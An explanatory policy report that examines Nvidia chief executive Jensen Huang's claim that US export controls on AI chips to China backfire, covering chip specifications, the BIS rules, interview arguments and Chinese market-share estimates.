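# Nvidia's argument that AI chip export controls backfire on the United States

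## Which chips and which rules is the argument about?

Since October 2022 the United States has required exporters to obtain a licence to sell its most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. Nvidia, a Californian firm that began in 1993 with graphics chips for computer games, has the most at stake. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), Nvidia turned towards AI after 2012, when researchers at the University of Toronto used its chips to build AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise objects in photographs. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, argues that the licence rules hurt the United States more than they hurt China. He says they hand the Chinese market to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, cost US companies tens of billions of dollars, push Chinese programmers off US software, and fail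 to slow Chinese AI.

Much of the dispute depends on which chip and which rule a speaker means. The dispute centres on two Nvidia chips, one nearly seven times as fast as the other. The United States has several kinds of restriction in force, and Nvidia mainly attacks one of them.

### What an AI chip does

An AI model is a set of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. In training, developers repeatedly feed the model text or images, measure the error in its predictions, and adjust the weights to reduce it. Running a finished model, called inference, uses the weights without changing them. A language model produces its answer one word fragment at a time, and each fragment requires another pass through the weights. Training and inference both consist almost entirely of multiplying and adding large grids of numbers. An AI chip, or accelerator, performs many thousands of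 these operations at once, and a large training run uses thousands of these chips linked together.

A chip does its arithmetic on a piece of silicon called the logic die. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the die hold the weights and feed them to it at a maximum rate called the memory bandwidth. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* warns that comparing chips by arithmetic alone is incomplete. The manufacturing process determines how many transistors fit on the die and how much power they draw. Engineers label processes in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer ones. Nvidia's last 7-nanometre chip was the A100 of 2020. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a late-2025 Council on Foreign Relations analysis that argues for keeping the controls, puts the limit of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, at 7 nanometres too.

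How fast a chip reads its memory can matter more than how fast it does arithmetic. Suppose a model's weights fill 70 gigabytes and the chip is serving one user. The chip must read all 70 gigabytes to produce each word-fragment. Nvidia's H100, first shipped in 2022, reads 3.35 terabytes a second, so it can produce at most about 48 fragments a second, however fast its arithmetic. The H20, which Nvidia weakened to fit US limits, has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but reads 4.0 terabytes a second, which raises the maximum to about 57. *The H20 Problem*, a paper from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, likewise put the H20 20% ahead of the H100 at inference and urged the government to block its sale. Arithmetic speed matters more when a chip serves many users together, because it can read the weights once for all of them, and it matters most in training.

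The memory in Nvidia's data-centre chips has improved more slowly than their arithmetic speed. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that the chips' speed on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double.

### How the rules measure a chip

US rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP):

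TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The factor of two counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Manufacturers' data sheets already count them that way, so TPP is the advertised trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length. The formula includes bit length because chips run faster on less precise numbers. Architects' Tech Alliance's *Analysis of Nvidia's China‑Specific Cut‑Down GPUs* lists the H20 at 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 296 trillion on 8-bit numbers, which both give a TPP of 2,368.

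The H200 has a TPP of 15,840 and a memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes a second, according to *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*. That makes it 6.7 times as fast as the H20 at arithmetic but only 1.2 times as fast at reading memory.

Whether a chip needs a licence depends on its TPP and its density, which is TPP divided by the area of the die in square millimetres. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs one. Between 1,600 and 4,800, the answer depends on density, which stops manufacturers from splitting one powerful chip into several small ones. The H200 is so dense that it would need a licence at any TPP above 1,600, and its actual TPP is almost ten times that, as the Institute for Progress also calculates. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below the thresholds, with a large die and much of its circuitry switched off. Its density is about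 2.9, and it would have needed a licence only at a density of 3.2 or a TPP of 2,400.

| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 0.15 |
| H200 | 15,840 | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| General licence threshold since 2023 | 4,800, or from 1,600 for dense chips | no limit | 0.3, or from 0.1 |
| Ceiling for case-by-case review since January 2026 | below 21,000 | below 6.5 | below 1.3 |

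The last column is in H100-equivalents, a unit used in almost every estimate of Chinese computing power. Epoch AI points out that a country's total compute depends on both the speed and the number of its chips, so a count of chips alone is misleading. Analysts instead convert each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its processing speed by that of one H100. A hundred thousand H20s come to about 15,000 H100-equivalents. But the unit doesn't account for memory. The H200 counts the same as the H100 because they share a logic die, although the H200 has six stacks of newer memory and the H100 has five. The H20 counts as less than a sixth of an H100, even though it outperforms the H100 at inference.

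### The kinds of control

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules. Its limits on finished AI chips, called the chip controls here, are the main target of Nvidia's argument. They depend on who owns the buyer as well as where it is, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, for example, also needs a licence. That requirement dates from November 2023, and BIS restated it on 31 May 2026, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026).

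Memory controls, which BIS added in December 2024, restrict HBM sold on its own. McGuire notes that the newer memory inside an H200 cannot be exported to China separately but can be exported there as part of an approved chip. Equipment controls cover the machines that make advanced chips. The first Trump administration introduced them, the Biden administration widened them, and allied governments apply their own.

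Another set of rules bars factories outside China from making advanced chips to Chinese designs. Washington claims authority over these factories because they rely on US technology. The most important is TSMC in Taiwan, which manufactures for Nvidia. Enforcement has failed badly at least once. McGuire reports that in 2023 and 2024 TSMC broke the rules by making nearly three million Ascend dies, the processors in Huawei's AI chips. In January 2025 BIS responded by presuming that an advanced logic chip falls under the controls unless the factory can show otherwise, though designers that BIS approves are treated more leniently. Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) extended the deadline for designers' applications to 31 December 2026.

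The newest kind, in force since November 2026, reaches overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies.

If Huawei makes few chips because it lacks memory and modern machines, its low output is better evidence of what the memory and equipment controls do than of what the ban on Nvidia's products does. Repealing only the chip controls would leave the other controls in place.

### What the government said the controls were for

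BIS presented the October 2022 rules mainly as a way to keep China from using advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons and improve its armed forces. The military aim still came first in the 2023 package, which Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* summarises as an effort to limit China's access to chips critical for military advantage. McGuire describes the aim more broadly, as maximising the US lead in AI by making it hard for China to develop or run models at scale.

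Official language has since moved in that direction. The January 2026 rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), refers to technological superiority and US leadership in AI. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a passage from the November 2026 rule, which says that its restrictions will weaken the ability of companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on US chips.

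The record also includes a commercial aim. In the press release for the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security commits the government to promoting the worldwide adoption of US technology for legitimate purposes and without endangering national security. Nvidia can fairly appeal to that aim when it counts lost customers as a failure of policy. But the aim is secondary, so a control that keeps China short of compute is working as intended even if it also reduces Nvidia's sales.

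### How the chip rules changed

- **October 2022.** BIS required licences for chips at or above the level of the A100. The test combined arithmetic speed with the speed of the links between chips, so Nvidia sold China versions with slower links and almost undiminished arithmetic.
- **October 2023.** BIS dropped the test of links and adopted the thresholds of TPP and density, effective 17 November. Nvidia then designed the H20.
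- **April 2025.** The government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence after all, which halted sales.
- **July 2025.** The administration reversed course and said it would grant licences for the H20. The requirement itself stayed, and officials approved only limited quantities, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*
- **8 December 2025.** President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government.
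- **15 January 2026.** BIS put the H200 decision into effect by replacing its presumption of denial with case-by-case review.
- **16 November 2026.** BIS released the rule on overseas data centres.

US permission has never guaranteed a sale, since Beijing has at times kept its own companies from buying.

The January 2026 rule was more restrictive than the announcement suggested. It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, provided they were already on sale in the United States. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to US customers, and they may not delay any US order. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment. Only exports from the United States qualify for the more lenient review, so chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan have to pass through the United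 States on the way to China. The Institute for Progress (2026) estimated that the rule could allow exports of up to one million chips.

Sellers must also show that the Chinese buyer will screen its customers and keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) casts doubt on how well this can work. Buyers can redirect chips after import or hide behind shell companies, and civilian and military use in China are hard to tell apart.

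### The rule of November 2026

Before this rule, a Chinese company could lawfully rent chips in Malaysia that it could not buy at home. BIS had concluded in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The new rule covers exports and transfers of the chips, which is narrower than treating remote access itself as an export, as some coverage describes it. Anyone who exports the chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a country needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Significant means more than 12 million TPP in total, or roughly 760 H200s. Linked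 data centres count together, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading the work across connected sites. The rule can also apply to a data centre that bought its chips for other customers and later starts serving Chinese ones.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule's remaining provisions. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence unless they are going to a qualifying US-owned buyer. Factories have fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer falls outside the controls. The rule also formally withdraws most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that BIS had declined to enforce.

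Morrison Foerster, working from the rule's text, report that BIS filed it for public inspection on 16 November and that it took effect on publication, on 19 November. They say that data centres already providing significant compute to the companies in question have 90 days to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions, and that goods already on their way have a separate, conditional allowance of 30 days. Press accounts differ on the start date and the 90-day period. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), reported on 16 November that the rule had taken effect immediately. Johnson wrote that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales had 90 days to obtain licences.

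The 90 days, counted from 19 November, end on 17 February 2027, which is also the date given in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). *SemiAnalysis* gives 21 December 2026 for goods in transit, presumably because the thirtieth day falls on a Saturday. BIS is taking public comments on the interim rule until 19 January 2027.

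## What exactly does Nvidia claim, and what would make it true?

Huang's case against the chip controls starts from how computing platforms grow. A platform here means a family of chips plus the software for programming them. When more of a company's chips are in use, more developers write programs for them. Better programs make the chips more useful, so the company sells more of them, which attracts still more developers. Huang credits this feedback loop with Nvidia's success. He set out the argument most fully in May 2025, in *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls, AI Factories*, from Ben Thompson's technology newsletter Stratechery.

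The same loop could work for Huawei. Huang says China has about half the world's AI developers, and those who cannot buy Nvidia's chips will buy Huawei's and learn to write software for them. Their purchases pay for better Huawei chips, and their software gives other customers a reason to choose Huawei too.

Huang extends the argument beyond China. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download and run. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 15 April 2026, Huang argued that if developers tune those models for Chinese chips, the models will run best on Chinese chips everywhere. Customers in India, Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia would then have a reason to build on Chinese hardware.

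In its strongest form, the argument accepts limits on sales to China. Huang told Patel that the United States should always have the best chips, get them first and have the most of them, and he pointed to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, as the way to keep US labs ahead. China would get older chips that were still good enough to keep customers from switching to Huawei. This limits how much compute the United States gives up, but a chip takes customers from Huawei only if they prefer it to Huawei's, and the more powerful it is, the more compute it adds to China. The H200, for example, would do more than the H20 both to hold Huawei back and to help Chinese labs train models.

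### Costly, ineffective or backfiring

"All in all, the export control was a failure," Huang told reporters at Computex on 21 May 2025, according to Axios. A policy can fail in several ways, and showing each kind of failure requires different evidence.

| Verdict | What it means | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Costly | The United States gave up something valuable | Sales, profits and tax revenue, compared with an estimate of what they would have been without the controls |
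| Ineffective | Chinese AI is about as strong as it would have been anyway | Chinese compute and model quality, compared with an estimate of both without the controls |
| Backfiring | The US lead is smaller than it would have been without the controls | The position of both countries, with and without the controls, over a stated period |

All of these verdicts depend on an estimate of what would have happened without the controls, which weakens some commonly cited evidence. Nvidia's lost sales are a cost of the controls, but a government may decide to accept it. An impressive Chinese model doesn't prove the controls ineffective, because its developers might have built a better one, or built it sooner, with more chips. Even rapid growth at Huawei doesn't prove that the controls backfired, because Huawei could double its output every year and China could still end up with less compute than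 if it had kept buying from Nvidia.

Huang's claim about lost revenue supports only the conclusion that the controls are costly, unless the loss also slows Nvidia's research. His claim that the controls fail to slow Chinese models, if correct, would mean they are ineffective. The argument that they backfire depends on his claims that the controls give China's market to Huawei and push Chinese developers off US software. He also needs to show that those losses eventually shrink the US lead.

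Whether export controls weaken the American lead depends on what that lead is in. The government's main aim was to keep China short of the compute it needs for advanced AI, above all for military use. Huang wants the United States to win at every layer of what he calls a five-layer cake: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. By his measure, losing China's chip market already counts as losing a lead, which makes his argument much easier to win. The loss matters by the government's measure only if it later leaves China with more compute or better models than it would otherwise have had.

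Huang complained to Patel that the controls sacrifice the chip layer to benefit the model layer. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replies that it matters little whose chip runs a model. That goes slightly too far, since spreading US technology is one of the government's secondary aims. But a policy backfires only if it sets back its own main goal.

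### Gains now against losses later

Testing the claim then means comparing two effects on the US lead. Denying China compute gives the United States some lead now, but the United States loses some lead later if the controls also make China's chip industry grow faster. Which effect is larger can depend on the year of measurement.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that without controls China would add 100 units of compute in the first year, from Nvidia and Chinese manufacturers together, and that the yearly addition would then grow by 50% a year. With controls, China adds only 40 units in the first year, but the yearly addition then grows by 80% a year because Chinese manufacturers have their home market to themselves. US compute is the same in both cases, and no chips wear out.

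| Year | Added that year, no controls | Added that year, controls | Total so far, no controls | Total so far, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| 2 | 150 | 72 | 250 | 112 |
| 4 | 338 | 233 | 813 | 475 |
| 6 | 759 | 756 | 2,078 | 1,651 |
| 7 | 1,139 | 1,360 | 3,217 | 3,011 |
| 8 | 1,709 | 2,449 | 4,926 | 5,460 |

In year 4, China adds 31% less compute than it would have without controls, and an analyst looking then would call the policy a success. In year 8, China adds 43% more than it would have without controls and its total compute is also higher, so the policy has backfired.

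The time until the yearly additions cross is:

years = ln(N ÷ C) ÷ ln(c ÷ n)

N and C are the first-year additions without and with controls, and n and c are the factors by which those additions grow each year. Here the result is ln(2.5) ÷ ln(1.8 ÷ 1.5), or about five years after the first. The result is very sensitive to the growth rates. If the controls raise growth from 50% to only 60%, instead of 80%, the crossing takes 14 years, and if they don't raise growth, it never happens.

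So for Huang's argument to hold, Huawei has to grow faster than it would have with Nvidia in the market, by enough, and for enough years, to make up the early shortfall. Equipment controls work against this because they limit how fast Chinese factories can expand. Thompson told Huang that Washington had its priorities backwards in restricting chips while China could still buy the machines to make them. A government that agreed could repeal the chip controls and tighten the equipment controls. But if the equipment controls already hold Huawei back, they also delay the crossing, which weakens the case for repealing the chip controls.

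Some years may also matter more than others. Patel argued that the next few are critical because AI models are becoming able to carry out serious cyberattacks. Anthropic, a US developer, had just announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from general release because it was so good at finding software flaws. Patel argued that US companies could repair those flaws before a Chinese lab had an equally capable model. A lead long enough for those repairs would be useful even if it later disappeared.

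Huang answered that if these years are critical, developers everywhere should be building on US technology during them. Patel asked how that would stop a cyberattack, and Huang said there was no guarantee either way. His reply makes sense if the main concern is which country's platform the world adopts, but it doesn't address the risk of a cyberattack. The early gains should matter more to someone who expects AI to bring dangerous new abilities within a few years, and the later losses to someone who expects a long commercial contest.

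### Do the premises fit together?

Patel said he was playing devil's advocate and did not know whether selling chips to China was a good idea. Much of his questioning tested whether Huang's premises could all be true at once.

Huang maintained that China already has plenty of compute. He said Anthropic had trained Mythos on a fairly ordinary amount of ordinary hardware, and that China has enough such hardware. He argued that Chinese companies can make up for slower chips by linking more of them together, because China has abundant electricity and empty data centres with the power already connected, and that its researchers can save compute through better algorithms. Patel replied that some estimates put China's computing power at a tenth of America's, and that the heads of Chinese AI labs name compute as their bottleneck. He also argued that a country that can train a dangerous model might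 still lack the compute to run it at scale, which matters because a million automated hackers are far more dangerous than a thousand.

The claims that China has plenty of chips and that it would be a huge market for Nvidia can both be true. Nvidia could lose a vast market while its former customers lost very little, provided that Huawei sold chips nearly as good in the quantities they wanted. A closed petrol station similarly loses the whole sale when a driver can fill up across the road at almost the same price.

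The argument therefore depends on Huawei fully replacing whatever Nvidia did not sell, and Patel asked Huang why he assumed it would. Patel said Huawei's 910C had between a third and half of the H200's speed and memory. Huang replied that Chinese companies use twice as many. That answer works only if Huawei can make twice as many chips, or three times as many at the lower end of Patel's range. When Patel asked how many chips Huawei had shipped, Huang said "millions", without saying how powerful they were.

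Huawei's output also matters because, if Huawei can sell every chip it makes whether or not Nvidia is in the market, keeping Nvidia out does not increase the number of chips Huawei sells. It may raise Huawei's prices and bring it more demanding customers, but it mostly leaves China with less compute. Huang's argument holds only if Huawei can expand production to fill the gap Nvidia leaves. If it cannot, the controls are more effective and China will find it harder to supply the market he describes without Nvidia.

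Some of Huang's figures weaken his claim that China has plenty of computing power. He told Patel that 7-nanometre chips are essentially equivalent to Hopper, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100 and H200, and that developers had trained most current models on Hopper. He also said that Blackwell, the next generation, is 50 times Hopper, though he did not say what the figure measured. He meant to show that design matters more than manufacturing process, since the transistors alone had improved by only about 75%. But if a Blackwell chip does the work of 50 Hoppers, a Chinese company with ten Hopper-class chips for every Blackwell chip a US competitor has would still have only a fifth of the capacity. Huang also put US compute at 100 times that of anywhere else. He was probably speaking loosely, but the controls are supposed to preserve a large US lead of this kind.

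Huang also calls Huawei formidable but says Nvidia would win if it could compete. Patel thought Huang was contradicting himself by claiming both that Nvidia's chips are far better and that China would do the same things without them. Huang answered, "In the absence of a better choice, you'll take the only choice you have." He is right on this point, because a strong company can still lose to a stronger one that customers already know, and banning the stronger one protects the weaker one while it improves. Governments impose tariffs to protect young industries for the same reason.

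It is unclear how much of Huawei's progress Huang attributes to the controls. He told Thompson that US restrictions had spurred China on, but also that he "fully expected China to be there every step of the way". He told Patel that the controls had accelerated China's chip industry, but also called Nvidia's product "a chip that they can make themselves". These statements are compatible if Chinese companies would have built advanced chips anyway, but more slowly. In that case, the controls account only for the extra speed, so Huang cannot count all of Huawei's growth as evidence that they backfired.

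Huang's case also depends on lock-in, the difficulty of switching to another chip maker once developers have built their software and skills around one. Patel offered Tesla and the iPhone as counterexamples, since both sold well in China and Chinese companies still built strong competitors. He added that Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Huang replied that drivers can easily switch car brands, but switching computing platforms takes a lot of time and money. He cited the long survival of x86 and Arm, the designs behind most processors in personal computers and phones.

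Patel's examples show that selling in China does not by itself keep local competitors from growing. They don't show that developers switch platforms easily, and Huang is right that the two cases differ. But Anthropic's practice shows that a well-funded lab can afford to switch. For Huang's forecast to come true, lock-in must be strong enough to keep developers on whichever platform they use, and the controls must be what moves them to Huawei's. Beijing can also move them. Ma (2025), in *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*, noted reports that Chinese regulators had told companies not to buy the chips Nvidia designed to meet US limits.

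Late in the debate, Patel asked Huang to set aside the benefits of selling and acknowledge that more compute could help China build dangerous models sooner. Huang responded by describing the harm of not selling. Earlier he had been more direct: "of course we're going to send them compute. So what?" He thought the gains to US technology were worth it. That position is coherent, but it is incompatible with the idea that the sales would make no difference to Chinese AI. Patel held that any additional compute helps a Chinese lab, and Huang held that any additional sale helps US industry. Both can be right, in which case the dispute is about which effect is larger.

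### How the case changed

In April 2025 Washington stopped sales of the H20. The next month Huang told Thompson that anyone who expected this to cut off Chinese AI was "deeply uninformed". That is a claim that the controls are ineffective, not that they backfire. He made the stronger claim on an earnings call that year, when he said that protecting Chinese chipmakers from US competition strengthens them abroad and weakens America's position.

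By October 2025 Nvidia assumed no sales in China in its forecasts. Huang told an interviewer from the trading firm Citadel Securities that policies which harm China can harm the United States as much or more, and he asked for nuance instead of an all-or-nothing approach. Washington approved the H200 two months later. When Huang spoke to Patel in April 2026, he said the damage had already happened but that it was not too late to act.

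In June, Huang put more stress on security. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says society needs 'new social norms'* (Boak, 2026) quotes him as saying that national security should be the top concern for every technology, but that officials should be very specific about the risk before they write export controls. A supporter of the chip controls could agree with this demand for a better-defined policy.

He returned to the stronger claim in an October interview that Bloomberg released on 9 November. "I think we made a mistake. And this mistake is hard to unwind," he said, as Carbonaro (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang's defense of China under scrutiny after alleged spy affair*. He also talked about serving the Chinese market "for as long as we can". In April he had dismissed as a loser's attitude the idea that Nvidia would lose China anyway. The October wording seems to allow for that loss, which would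 weaken his argument from preventing the loss to delaying it.

On 1 December 2026, in written remarks for two House committees, Huang argued that banning all chip sales would push China to build its own industry and give Huawei an opening, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). He accepted that national security requires some limits on sales. A total ban is easier to argue against than the existing policy, under which BIS has reviewed applications for chips such as the H200 case by case since January. Nvidia itself had stopped shipping the H200 to China before the remarks, during the 11 days in November between the announcement of Huang's resignation and his reinstatement.

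Two days later he appeared before the Senate Banking Committee, whose members were mainly concerned with smuggling. The chairman, Tim Scott, said in his opening remarks that if advanced chips are reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

Huang's written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), gives three principles for keeping the United States ahead in AI. The first is that the country is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. The second is that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. The third is that open models matter to America's freedom to innovate. Huang had pressed this last point in July, when he argued that US companies should remain free to use Chinese open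 models, as Liang (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang, Silicon Valley pushback against ban on Chinese open source AI*.

Huang does not write in the statement that the controls strengthen Huawei, fail to slow Chinese AI or leave the United States worse off. He describes the approach to China as a matter of earnest debate and says that Nvidia's responsibility is to comply with whatever the government decides. The first principle restates the aim of his earlier argument without the claim about cause and effect. A supporter of the controls could accept all three principles and even cite the second in their favour, since limits on sales to China help Americans keep more of the best chips. The omission is not a retraction, since Huang had told the House two days earlier that a ban would help China's chip industry.

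## Did the controls hand Nvidia's Chinese market to Huawei?

Nvidia has lost most of its AI chip sales in China, and a US rule caused the steepest part of the fall. But Washington has twice agreed to let Nvidia sell again, in 2025 and 2026, and both times Beijing kept most of the chips out. Huang is therefore right that Nvidia lost these sales, but US controls are only part of the reason.

### How much of the market did Nvidia lose?

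Huang says Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls. In May 2025 he said its share had fallen to 50%, and in October 2025 he said it was zero. He repeated the figure of zero in a 2026 podcast interview and said that US policy had "already largely backfired," according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026).

Outside analysts describe a slower decline. Tom's Hardware reports that the brokerage Bernstein put Nvidia's share at 66% in 2024. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reports that Bernstein estimated Nvidia's share at about 40% for 2025, roughly level with Huawei's, and forecast about 8% for Nvidia and 50% for Huawei in 2026. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites a 2025 figure of 55% for Nvidia from Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm.

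| Period | Nvidia's share | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| Before the controls | about 95% | Huang |
| 2024 | 66% | Bernstein |
| May 2025 | 50% | Huang |
| All of 2025 | about 40% | Bernstein |
| All of 2025 | 55% | Hutong Research |
| October 2025 | 0% | Huang |
| 2026 (forecast) | about 8% | Bernstein |

These figures conflict less than they seem to, because Huang's zero refers to new sales at one moment, while the estimates for 2025 average over a year in which sales stopped partway through. On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales for the quarter ending 27 April. It sold no H20s to China in the next quarter.

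Even so, the estimates for 2025 look high. If Chinese companies had spread their spending evenly over the year and bought only Nvidia chips until 9 April, when 27% of the year had passed, Nvidia would have finished 2025 with 27% of the market. Either the companies bought unusually heavily in the first months, perhaps because they expected a ban, or the estimates include Nvidia products other than the H20, such as weaker cards or smuggled chips.

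Huang's 95% is harder to check. When he repeated it to the Associated Press in June 2026, he didn't say which year he meant or whether he was counting revenue or chips.

### What counts as the Chinese market?

A company's share of revenue can differ a lot from its share of chips sold. If Nvidia sells one chip for $30,000 and Huawei sells two for $15,000 each, they have equal shares of revenue, but Huawei has sold two-thirds of the chips. Neither figure shows which company supplied more computing power.

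Nvidia's share of new sales also falls much faster than its share of the chips in use, because data centres keep running the chips they already own. If the Chinese market grew by 60% a year from 2024, roughly the rate the research firm TrendForce forecast for 2026, Bernstein's percentages would give Nvidia 8% of sales in 2026 but 29% of all sales from 2024 to 2026. Including chips bought before 2024 would raise its share of the total further.

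Most estimates of the Chinese market also leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Hutong's lead technology analyst, Sigrid Wang, told Kok and colleagues that overseas data centres supply about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms. Those data centres run largely on Nvidia chips. If Nvidia supplied all of that rented capacity and 40% of the capacity inside China, it would supply 58% of the total.

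Estimates of market share also depend on which products are counted. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weak enough to comply with US limits. Their combined list price exceeds $35 billion. Huawei expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue for 2026. If that is half the market, as Bernstein forecast, the whole market is worth about $24 billion. If Nvidia delivers the cards and Beijing lets them in, counting them as AI chips could make Nvidia the largest supplier again.

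Chinese companies never stopped buying from Nvidia, according to its accounts. Customers with headquarters in China or Hong Kong spent $9.7 billion in the quarter to April 2025 and $4.0 billion in the quarter after the H20 ban. In the quarter to 26 July 2026 they spent $7.9 billion, although Nvidia's shipments of Hopper data-centre chips to China were less than $0.9 billion. The rest presumably included graphics cards, networking equipment and chips for data centres outside China. These totals are an imperfect guide to Chinese demand because Nvidia classifies sales by where the direct customer has its headquarters. If a Chinese manufacturer buys Nvidia chips and puts them in servers for a European client, the sale counts as Chinese.

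Huang's figure of zero is therefore accurate only for new sales of Nvidia's data-centre AI chips inside China from about mid-2025 to mid-2026. That is still a very large loss, and it is the one that matters most for his argument, since he wants Chinese data centres to keep running on Nvidia's platform.

Huawei takes only part of the market share that Nvidia loses. On Bernstein's figures, Nvidia's share falls by 32 percentage points between 2025 and 2026, while Huawei's rises by about 10. Other suppliers' combined share rises from about 20% to about 42%. ABC News describes the beneficiaries as local rivals led by Huawei, so smaller Chinese chip designers probably take most of the rest. This weakens the claim that the controls created one dominant rival, though a crowded domestic industry could also become a problem for Nvidia.

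### What caused the decline?

US rules best explain the fall in Nvidia's Chinese sales in the spring of 2025. Chinese customers had just spent $4.6 billion in one quarter on the H20, even though it was a weakened chip, and they stopped because the US government required a licence to export it. The Chinese government had not yet begun its campaign against the chip, and Huawei had not suddenly caught up.

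The earlier drop in Nvidia's share, from Huang's 95% to Bernstein's 66%, is harder to explain. From October 2022 Nvidia could sell China only weakened chips, which made Chinese alternatives more attractive and probably reduced what customers would pay. But Chinese chips were also improving, and part of the gap may come from differences between Huang's measure and Bernstein's.

Chinese industrial policy explains why alternatives existed. In 2014 the government set up a national investment fund for the chip industry, usually called the Big Fund. The next year it published Made in China 2025, a plan for Chinese companies to supply 70% of the country's core components and basic materials by 2025. A second Big Fund followed in 2019. Huawei unveiled its first Ascend chips in October 2018, four years before the chip controls and seven months before the United States imposed sanctions on the company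 itself.

Those sanctions restricted Huawei's purchases of US technology from May 2019. A year later, Washington extended them to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with US equipment. Beijing learned from them that the United States would cut off a leading Chinese company. ABC News dates Chinese chipmakers' rush towards self-sufficiency to 2019. Huang can cite this as evidence that US restrictions encourage Chinese competitors, but the rush began three years before the chip controls, so they can't have started it.

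Industrial policy alone doesn't explain why Nvidia's share fell when it did. If Huang's 95% figure is right, eight years of state funds and targets had barely reduced that share by 2022. The controls are the obvious candidate for the cause of the later fall, but the release of ChatGPT is another. OpenAI released it less than two months after the October 2022 rules, and from then on governments everywhere treated AI chips as strategic goods. That would have given Beijing a stronger reason to want its own chips even if Nvidia had remained free to sell in China.

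Nvidia failed to win its customers back after Washington relented mainly because of Beijing's instructions to Chinese companies. Neither the US rules nor the older industrial policy explains that failure.

### The H20 reopening of 2025

The two times Washington relaxed its export controls are the nearest thing to an experiment on Huang's claim. If US rules alone had kept Nvidia out of China, its sales there should have recovered afterward.

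The Trump administration said in July 2025 that it would license the H20, and Nvidia received licences in August. That month, Chinese officials pressed companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips, especially companies with government ties, according to Fortune (2025), which cites reporting by Bloomberg and the Financial Times. The officials asked whether the chips were a security risk. Americans had been discussing whether to build back doors (hidden ways to gain access) and kill switches (ways to disable a chip remotely) into Nvidia's products.

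At the end of August, Nvidia estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s to China that quarter if "geopolitical" issues were settled (Fortune, 2025). On 17 September, TechCrunch reported that China had told its technology companies not to buy Nvidia's AI chips. In the end, Nvidia earned only about $60 million under those licences, 1% to 3% of what it had thought it could ship in one quarter. "Sizable purchase orders never materialized," Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, told investors on the *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). She blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China.

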